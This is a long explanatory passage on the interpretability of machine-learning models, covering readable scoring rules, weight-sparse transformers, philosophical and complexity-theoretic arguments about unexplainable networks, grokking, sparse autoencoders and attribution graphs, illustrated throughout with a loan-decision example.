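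Rudin's conclusion is persuasive for a decision like this loan, where two curves reproduce the network exactly. She also gives practical reasons for it. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 5 per cent of forms with five entries. People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could see the formula would know to consider the seriousness of the crime separately.

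A readable rule can still be unfair. The three-rule list that matches COMPAS predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no criminal record, but not for a woman of the same age who also has no record. Anyone who reads the list can see this difference and object to it.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. The milder rule seems easier to enforce, because under the ban a company that has never tried to build a readable model can truthfully say it knows of none.

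Neither proposal settles what to do when the readable model is slightly worse. Suppose that, among 10,000 applicants, a network wrongly refuses 900 people and a points card wrongly refuses 1,000. The card would be better for applicants if its clear reasons helped over 100 more people get wrong refusals reversed than the network would, for instance because applicants could point to facts that the card omits. That could happen, but the lender would have to test it, since the people in the apartment experiments who saw the formula were worse at correcting its mistakes.

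### Language models with most weights set to zero

No one has built a points card that can write a letter or a computer program. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have tried to make language models more readable by removing most of their internal connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next piece of text in computer code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero.

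A unit with few connections is less able to mix many features. To check whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for each task's circuit, the smallest part of the model that could do the task while every other unit stayed fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. When the team removed only the circuits for their tasks, performance collapsed.

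Another circuit detects whether a list contains a second list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than a diagram of it would be.

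Later work casts doubt on whether some circuits faithfully represent what the model does. Drori, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), repeated the method on English stories and generally found smaller circuits in sparse models, although the advantage was weak on one of three tasks. He then tried a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that performed the task with over 95 per cent accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it.

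In another of Drori's tests, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. When both people were the same sex, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, so the model could not have been using them. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. He also set the unused units to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made his circuits less faithful than OpenAI's. Still, a small circuit taken from a larger model is an after-the-fact explanation, and it can be wrong in the way Rudin describes.

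*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids some of this problem by examining single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have an understandable role, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the team could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a challenge. Even the smaller version of Nubank's model has about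 24 million weights.

Gao and colleagues don't expect to build the most capable language models this way. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to use the readable models as a guide to what happens inside ordinary ones. They have also begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with links that translate activity between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and passed the change through the links to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark.

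## Arguments that some learned systems cannot be explained in principle

Sparse training makes a language model easier to understand but far more expensive, so lenders, hospitals and public agencies will probably keep using ordinary networks. Some philosophers and computer scientists think no amount of work would let people explain some of these networks. Much of the debate uses a definition of opacity that the philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed for computer simulations.

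In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the parts she must know to judge whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

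Whether a process is essentially opaque therefore depends on who is trying to understand it. A calculation that overwhelms every human might be easy for an agent with a much better memory. The answer also depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys notes that one person may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include. Nubank's larger model is essentially opaque to the bank's customers and staff if all 330 million of its weights are relevant. But if a customer needs to know only which changes to her file would have reversed a refusal, she could perhaps learn everything relevant in a minute.

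The definition doesn't settle which of these views is right, so anyone who argues that a network is unexplainable also has to say what an explanation must contain.

### When every faithful description is too long

The simplest argument is about size:

1. A faithful explanation of a network says what the network does with every possible input.
2. For some networks, even the shortest such explanation is longer than anyone could take in.
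3. So nobody can understand a faithful explanation of those networks.

In 1977 the computational psychologist David Marr described phenomena that depend on many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli applies Marr's idea to both neural networks and human reasoning.

Counting shows that some rules have no short exact description. If a lender records 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible files. A lending rule has to approve or refuse each one, so there are 2 to the power of about 1.07 billion possible rules. A book of a million characters, using an alphabet of 100, can contain any of about 2 to the power of 6.6 million texts. Each text can describe at most one rule, so almost none of the rules has an exact description that would fit in a book of that length.

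But training favours rules that exploit regularities in past cases, so the result is not a random rule, and regularities make short descriptions possible. The loan network's rule, for example, takes only two sentences to describe.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", under which any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. "Simpler" here can only mean simpler than the model's shortest equivalent, because a network with 330 million weights, two inputs and no ReLU units reduces exactly to a short weighted sum. Humphreys similarly writes that a simulation's opacity would disappear if mathematicians found a direct solution to its equations, even though the simulation would have as many steps as before. Nobody knows how short the shortest equivalent of Nubank's model is.

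Zerilli rejects the demand that an explanation cover everything, just as he and his colleagues argued that people can explain a choice without describing neurons. He argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified if the explanation is brief and lets them predict what the system will do with other inputs significantly better than chance. It doesn't have to describe the system's internal workings. If a program treated a woman's Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, knowing this would be enough for her to challenge her risk score, even if nobody could follow the rest of the calculation.

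The lender might tell the refused applicant, who earns 40,000 euros and owes 30,000, that it turns down people whose debt is high for their income, and that this summary correctly predicts 95 per cent of its network's decisions. She can use the summary to plan, with a small risk that it will be wrong. It helps her much less to contest her own refusal, because she may be among the other 5 per cent, or the network may have refused her for some other reason that tends to go with high debt. Zerilli would still value an explanation that cited race when the model had used only age and criminal history, as long as it predicted the scores accurately. He grants that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading, and it would not meet the Court of Justice's requirement that a company explain the procedure it actually applied.

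He asks that these explanations predict decisions at least as well as the reasons human officials give, but concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well those reasons predict decisions. He also concedes that when many factors contribute about equally, a short list may not predict reliably and a full list may be unreadable, so the argument from size still applies to networks of that kind.

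### Questions that take too long to answer

Some searches for an explanation would take too long even for a computer. Suppose a loan applicant's file contains 3,000 yes-or-no facts, and the lender wants to know whether changing some set of five would have got the applicant the loan. There are about two quadrillion such sets. At a million runs of the network per second, trying them all would take about 64 years. Trying every set of ten would take about 500 trillion years.

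A cleverer method might not have to try them all. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked for which questions and models an efficient method exists, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They considered models that take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer:

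| Question | Decision tree | Single weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval? | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

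An income of 10,000 euros guarantees a refusal by itself, because the loan network refuses anyone who earns that amount, whatever they owe. Neither the refused applicant's income nor her debt guarantees a refusal by itself, because she could have got the loan with the same income and a lower debt, or with the same debt and a higher income.

The other labels in the table stand for classes of hard problems. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that solved any NP problem instantly, and researchers believe #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still. Most computer scientists think none of these problems has an efficient method, though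 nobody has proved it.

Neural networks can be this hard to explain because ReLU units can compute logical operations. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, ReLU(1 − x) swaps yes and no, and ReLU(x + y − 1) gives 1 only if x and y are both 1. Barceló and colleagues show that such units can reproduce any logical formula. Someone could therefore take a difficult timetabling puzzle and build a network that approves an application exactly when the facts in it solve the puzzle. Finding out whether any change would get a refused applicant approved would then mean finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. A method that did this efficiently for every network would also solve all such puzzles efficiently.

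The results mean that some networks would defeat any efficient method. They leave open whether ordinary trained networks are among them, since lenders don't train networks to encode timetabling puzzles. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that this focus on the worst case is a limitation. A model also isn't necessarily unexplainable because some questions about it are hard to answer. Their table lists finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision as NP-complete even for decision trees, which many people consider the most readable models.

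*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies similar questions about circuits, the parts of a network that can produce some behaviour by themselves. One question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that gives the same output as the whole network. Many versions of this question are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, even when the network has few layers. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, many such questions also have no efficient algorithm that gets close to the best answer or is right with high probability.

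Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that real problems seem to be at least as hard as it suggests. Their evidence is that experimenters' search methods often find circuits that don't behave like the full network. But those failures could also come from poor search methods, which researchers may improve.

They also found easier questions that are still useful. If a circuit is allowed to contain some unnecessary units, a computer can efficiently find a circuit with one known breaking point, a unit whose removal changes the output. For example, an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 gets a score of 3 from the loan network, enough for a loan. Removing the excess-debt unit leaves her score at 3. Removing the surplus unit as well lowers it to 0, so the surplus unit is a breaking point. Research on automated searches with provable guarantees continues, for example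 in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

An easier question is usually enough for the refused applicant too. She needs a change that would reverse the decision and that she can manage, but it doesn't have to be the smallest one. The lender can check any suggestion by running the network once. If she suspects that her sex counted against her, the lender can change that entry and run her file again. Hardness matters more to an auditor who wants a guarantee that sex never affects any decision, because the guarantee must cover every possible file. It also matters to an applicant when the search finds no change that would help, because the lender may be unable to tell whether none exists or the search missed one.

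### Features that match no human concept

Rafael Alvarado and Paul Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, called another obstacle "representational opacity". Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how Humphreys later applied the idea to neural networks. A network's learned representations may not translate into terms that people use. In psychiatry, for example, specialists typically help choose which measurements to take from a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network can instead derive its own measurements from the pixels, and it may be hard to say how they relate to psychiatry. Ratti also cites the philosopher Florian Boge on the point that human concepts often don't capture what a system uses to make its predictions.

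To get from here to the conclusion that some networks are unexplainable takes four steps:

1. Explaining a decision means stating the features behind it in concepts that the listener has.
2. Some networks use features that match no human concept.
3. People cannot acquire the missing concepts.
4. So people cannot understand an explanation of those networks' decisions.

The weakest claim is that people can't learn the concepts these systems use. One training step can turn the loan network's concept of excess debt into a blend of debt and income that has no everyday name, but a lender could still define it for applicants, for example as the amount by which their debt exceeds 10,000 euros plus a tenth of their income. People learn new concepts throughout their lives, and researchers have taught chess grandmasters some from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

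A feature might instead depend on thousands of transactions, with so many exceptions that no definition of reasonable length could capture it. The obstacle would again be size. There could also be features that human minds can't grasp for some other reason, but clear examples are hard to find. Zerilli mentions a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a feature anyone can understand once someone points it out. However, people are less likely to notice and report features they can't put into words, so examples like the snow are poor evidence of how common such features are.

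People can also use a feature that they don't understand. Suppose a tool told the refused applicant that she scores 7 on the network's feature 212, and that closing one credit card would lower this to 5 and get her the loan. That would give her recourse, but she couldn't judge whether feature 212 is a good reason to refuse anyone, and the lender might not be able to either. It would be better for her to learn the concept, but few applicants would study for weeks to get a loan, as a grandmaster might to understand a new idea in chess.

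### Whether a fully explained model would be weaker

Cheng argues that a large language model would lose what makes it valuable if people could explain it completely. The argument compares language models with expert systems, programs that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
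2. Then a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. But expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So no set of rules covers everything the model can do, and people cannot fully explain it.

Cheng concludes that the model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that readable rules can't fully capture.

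Defining a full explanation as a set of human-readable rules might require only that people can read each rule. The model's own arithmetic would then qualify, because anyone can understand an instruction to multiply one number by 0.3 and add the result to another. These rules describe everything the model does, and a computer that followed them would be exactly as capable as the model.

The definition might instead require that one person can take in all the rules together. That person would have to grasp everything the model can do in chemistry, French and tax law. It seems very likely that nobody could. But this repeats the argument from size, and the comparison with expert systems adds little to it.

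The claim that any such rules amount to an expert system relies on two meanings of the term. In the broad sense, an expert system is any set of if-then rules. In the historical sense, it is a set that specialists and engineers managed to write. The rules people wrote were too weak, but that doesn't show that every possible set would be. Suppose that in 1985 a bank interviewed its loan officers and wrote down a rule that predicted defaults less well than the loan network does. Someone could still work out another readable rule from the network's formula, and that rule, which the bank hadn't found, would match the network exactly.

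Cheng expects this kind of reply and argues that expert systems failed for a deeper reason. Cheng thinks that separate words and rules can never capture quantities that depend on one another continuously. In an old Chinese story, for example, a cook called Ding carves an ox perfectly. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade already is, and so on. But mathematical formulas often do capture such quantities. The expression income − 3 × debt + 2 has only a few symbols, yet it gives exact scores for a continuous range of incomes and debts. Differential equations can describe several quantities that continuously affect one another.

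The story is more convincing when applied to skills. Cheng mentions the sociologist Harry Collins, who thought that physics could fully explain how to ride a bicycle, although riders can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation. A person might likewise understand an explanation of a language model without being able to write as well as the model.

Cheng also argues that AI systems could not supply the missing explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem would stop a model from fully explaining itself and a larger model would itself need explaining. But Gödel's theorem concerns which statements certain formal systems can prove, and it doesn't prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself. Programmers have long written programs that print their own full text. People can also use a larger model's explanations without understanding that model if they can check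 the explanations, as a lender can check a counterfactual.

Even if Cheng is right that no one could fully explain a language model, a lender that used one to assess applicants might still be able to explain a refusal. The applicant wants to know how the model treated her income and debt, and doesn't need an explanation that also covers unrelated tasks such as translation. Cheng doesn't dismiss such partial explanations, and thinks interpretability research should aim for local understanding and reducing the most dangerous blind spots.

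### Knowing what a system is for and how it performs

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that the debate focuses too much on systems' inner workings. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use, so others can ask what its goals were, which alternatives the builders rejected and how they tested it. Outsiders can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that relies on the quality of borrowers' clothes, because well-dressed people tend to have higher incomes. Careful testing should lead the lender to reject this model, since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. Kroll considers it malpractice for a company to use a system that it cannot show is fit for its purpose, and thinks the company should not be able to blame the technology.

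He accepts that learned systems are generally hard to understand as mechanisms, so he doesn't refute the arguments from size or computation. But he thinks people can often govern a system well without understanding its mechanism. People can learn a great deal from outcomes alone. Without access to COMPAS's formula, ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

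Ratti makes a similar reply to Humphreys about science, arguing that scientists can keep meaningful control over important parts of a machine-learning project even when they can't interpret the network's representations. On his account, their control increases as the system's results better meet the standards of their field and as someone can better trace how the system reached them.

Kroll's approach would answer one of the refused applicant's questions, whether the lender is justified in using the network. She could learn that the lender designed it to predict missed payments, tested it on past borrowers and checked whether it treated men and women differently, but not that she would have got the loan with a debt of 13,300 euros. Kroll opposes an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity, partly because he thinks it diverts attention from effects on whole groups and from the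 unequal power between people and those who run the systems. That is a good reason to want more than individual explanations, but this applicant still wouldn't know how to get a loan.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes transparency about the algorithm, about the code that implements it, and about how that code ran on particular hardware and data. When a system is too complex to make fully transparent, she recommends aiming for whichever kind is most useful for the task. If the lender's records wrongly showed a debt of 30,000 euros, the applicant would need transparency about the run on her own data, which would reveal the mistake without requiring anyone to understand the network.

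### Unexplainable to whom

A lender that says its network "cannot be explained" may mean that nobody has explained it yet, that no human could understand it unaided, or that no agent of any kind could.

The failure of expert systems and the difficulty of naming learned features mostly support the claim that nobody has explained these networks yet. Under Humphreys's basic definition, a system is opaque at a particular time, because people can later learn what they don't know now. A lender whose network is opaque only in this sense can't honestly tell applicants that an explanation is impossible.

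The argument from size can support the stronger claim that, if every weight is relevant, no unaided person could know all the relevant elements of Nubank's model. But people rarely work unaided. A search program, for example, can find a counterfactual that a person could never have found by hand but can easily understand. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and that an agent's nature limits how low the opacity of a given process can be for that agent. He leaves open whether people can sometimes turn a process into a different, less opaque one, as replacing the loan network with two curves would do.

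It is much harder to show that no agent could explain a network. A network's calculation has a finite number of steps, and an agent with enough time and memory could inspect them all. Zerilli calls this a "mathematical glass box", but adds that such access does not by itself explain what the parts mean. The results on computation limit even very powerful machines, but only in the worst case and only when time is short. Ramón Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limitations of agents. If so, even a more capable agent might not be able to remove it.

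A decision can also become unexplainable to everyone if the lender retrains its network every month and keeps no copy of the old weights. No future discovery or more powerful computer will bring back the network that refused the applicant. The lender could have avoided this kind of opacity by saving the weights. Kroll argues that companies can always build systems that reproduce their past results.

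## What has been read from inside trained networks

What people could understand in principle may differ from what they can find in an actual trained network. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to recover a network's computation from its weights and internal activity. A method such as SHAP needs only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas these researchers study what the hidden units compute in between. In the loan network, one hidden unit computes the surplus and the other the excess debt, and anyone can check this against the weights. Researchers have come close to an explanation this complete for a few very small trained networks, and have partial results for large ones.

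### A network that adds by going round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. This network's clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly too. Nobody had given it a method. From its weights and activity, the team worked out that it had learned this one:

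1. Treat each number as a turn around a circle. The number a becomes an angle of w × a, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
2. Add the two turns, using identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, turn back by c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

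This is 1 if c is correct, and lower otherwise.
4. Repeat the calculation with several values of w, add up the results for each c, and choose the c with the highest total.

Each w equals 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network the team studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value of k would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1, because 8 × 14 is 112 and a full turn is 113. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct answer totals 5.

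Nanda and colleagues tested whether this account was correct. A formula with just those five cosines reproduced 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores for every answer to every sum. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula built from a single value of k. When the team replaced those units with their formulas, the network's accuracy did not change.

The deletion tests are the most convincing evidence for the account. Removing any one of the five values from the network's output made it much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its error by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. When the team removed the part of the hidden activity that mattered according to the account, the network did worse than if it had treated all 113 answers as equally likely.

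The account also explained why the network, which soon got every training sum right, did badly on new sums for thousands of rounds and then improved abruptly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five values over time and found that the circular method had grown gradually between about round 1,400 and round 9,400. The abrupt improvement came afterwards, as training removed the answers the network had memorised. Stein and Raidl doubt that people will get far in understanding how training goes. Nanda and colleagues did in this case, but they needed the finished network to know what to track, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

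*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that the circular method has also been found in a different type of network. But *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some networks trained on the same sums learn another algorithm, which they named "pizza", and that a network can run several algorithms in parallel. A lender that had fully decoded one network therefore could not assume that the explanation would still hold after the network was retrained.

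People clearly understood the representations that this network had learned by itself, but the case is weaker evidence about networks in general. In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on funding for mathematics, Park (2026) points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure, the mathematics of breaking a pattern into waves. If the network had used mathematics that nobody knew, the same careful work might have turned up nothing. Clock arithmetic also has a short, exact rule for the network to find, while nobody knows of one for predicting who will repay a loan.

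### Separating features that share the same units

Larger networks seldom have units as tidy as these. Because of superposition, each feature in Nubank's model may be spread over many of the 1,024 numbers that it produces for a customer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to pull such features apart. On a model like Nubank's, it would work roughly like this:

1. Run the bank's network on millions of customers and record the 1,024 numbers for each.
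2. Train the autoencoder to turn each customer's numbers into a much longer list, of perhaps 50,000 strengths, none of them negative, and then to rebuild the original numbers from that list.
3. Penalise it for errors in rebuilding and also for using many strengths, so that almost all 50,000 are zero for any one customer.
4. For each place on the list, look at the customers with the highest strengths and try to name what they have in common.

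In symbols, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x stands for the recorded numbers, x̂ for the rebuilt ones and each f for a strength, and λ sets how heavily the strengths count. The idea behind the penalty is that most facts are untrue of most people. A customer might gamble and have irregular wages, but she will not have all the thousands of other features that the network can store. With luck, one place on the list will be high for gamblers and zero for everyone else.

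The penalty can also make the autoencoder list features that the network does not have. In the example of two units that stored three facts as three arrows, a customer who gambled and had irregular wages was represented as (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can rebuild this point from two strengths of 1, one for each fact. But if its list has room for a fourth arrow that points at (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the point from a single strength of 1 and halve the penalty. "Gamblers with irregular wages" would then appear on the list as if it were one of the network's features.

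### Tracing one answer through a network

A list of features does not show how a network uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to draw the route from one input to one output, called an attribution graph. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

A person can draw the graph for the loan network by hand. Each arrow carries the value at its starting point multiplied by the weight on the connection. For the applicant with income 4 and debt 3, income contributes +4 to the surplus unit and debt contributes −3, for a total of 1. Debt also contributes +3 to the excess-debt unit, which has an added constant of −1, for a total of 2. The surplus unit then contributes +1 to the score and the excess-debt unit contributes −4, for a total of −3.

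A language model has too many units, and most of them respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues need more steps:

1. Train a stand-in for the model's hidden units, made of sparse features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the units compute instead of just rebuilding their activity. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest stand-in had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word or fragment of a word.
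2. Run the model and the stand-in on one piece of text, and add a correction wherever they differ.
3. Calculate the arrows between features. To keep these simple, hold fixed the part of the model, called attention, that decides which earlier words to draw on.
4. Remove the weakest features and arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.
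5. Name the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group similar ones.
6. Return to the original model, weaken or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The corrections in step 2 make the stand-in's output match the model's exactly, but the two may still compute it differently. When the team altered features in a smaller model and its stand-in, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged much more over the following layers. Without corrections, the best stand-in for that model predicted the same next word as the model only about half the time. Step 6 is essential because a graph remains a hypothesis until someone tests it on the real model.

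### What the graphs showed in a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed the model reaching the answer, Austin, through an intermediate step rather than only from memory. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin, alongside a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

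One set of examples is closer to decisions about people. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain under the ribs, a headache and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. This is a good question if the doctor suspects pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the description had not mentioned.

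In the graph, features for the patient's symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the team suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits those other disorders. Such an account could help a doctor because it shows the diagnosis behind the suggestion and an alternative she should rule out.

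In a less clear case, a man had tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the graph did not show whether the model had compared the two conditions in this way, and the features for a blocked artery got little input from any of the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues say the model seems to use many rules of thumb at once, some of them sounder than others.

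They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, although they chose their labels before running the tests. They say that even in the successful cases, from which they drew their published examples, the account covers only a small fraction of what the model does. Some failures have a known cause. For instance, the method holds attention fixed, so it cannot show why the model drew on one word and not another.

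A method that can explain one case in four is useful for science, because researchers can choose which cases to study. But a lender has a duty to explain its decision to any applicant who asks, and it would have nothing to tell an applicant whose refusal was among the other three-quarters.

### Where simpler tools did better

If sparse features are the concepts that a model really uses, they should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this and published negative results in 2025. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful requests to a language model, including requests that users had disguised, for example as role play. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, with weights fitted to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

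The linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of disguise absent from the training examples. A probe limited to one feature from the autoencoder failed to fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar disguises. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but keep them as one tool among others.

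Smith and colleagues do not know why the autoencoders did worse than the probe. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoders correctly found none and the probe combined many concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the autoencoders missed it. The difference matters a great deal for reading a network's own concepts, but the experiment can't settle it.

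The autoencoders did help in one way, by quickly revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant details, such as ending in a bracket, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. Caruana's team needed a way to find faults that nobody had thought of, because they worried about patterns like the asthma rule that they didn't know about. A linear probe can't do this by itself, because someone has to decide what to look for and label examples of it. But autoencoders may not be needed here either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) spotted such shortcuts about as well with simple methods.

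A more basic doubt is whether the features mean anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features to check which ones autoencoders recovered. They report that three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can thus reconstruct a network's activity fairly well from the wrong features.

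They also tested real language models, using autoencoders in which some components kept random values. On three standard tests, these scored about the same as fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the features can be interpreted | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few features detect a known property | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How well changing features changes the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

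A convincing appearance proves little here, as with saliency maps that hardly change when someone randomises the network. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests are too weak to certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They do not claim that the features are meaningless. The partly random versions still learned their other components from the data, and some of what they learned may have been real. Lindsey and colleagues also had evidence beyond these scores for the Dallas and pre-eclampsia examples, because they predicted particular changes in the model's answers and then saw them.

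### When several accounts fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour. Some of its authors had shown this earlier in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025), using networks trained on simple logical tasks and small enough for a systematic search through the possible explanations. Different circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could each pass the usual causal tests.

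A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this happens. Suppose a lender flags a joint application for checking if exactly one of the two partners has defaulted before. Let x and y be 1 for a partner who has defaulted and 0 for one who has not. The network computes

flag = ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1)

One engineer says that the first unit counts the defaulters, the second detects when both partners have defaulted, and the network subtracts two from the count in that case. Another says that the difference between the two units shows whether at least one partner has defaulted, the second unit shows whether both have, and the network subtracts "both" from "at least one". Both accounts are exact. If an auditor changes the units to test the first account, the results will also fit the second account, because the two describe the same pair of numbers in different terms.

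The couple loses nothing by this, since both accounts give the same answer about any change in their circumstances. The problem is more serious when accounts agree on every tested case but disagree on others. A few hundred files may fit two rival accounts of a lending network equally well, but the accounts may lead to different predictions about an applicant whose file is unusual. Researchers then have to look for a case where the accounts disagree, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that very long lists would cause mistakes.

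### Teaching a chess program's ideas to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn new concepts from a trained network. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the chess program's internal activity for patterns that accompanied its choice of one plan over another. They kept the patterns that seemed new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples, since a pattern that no network can learn is unlikely to be teachable to people.

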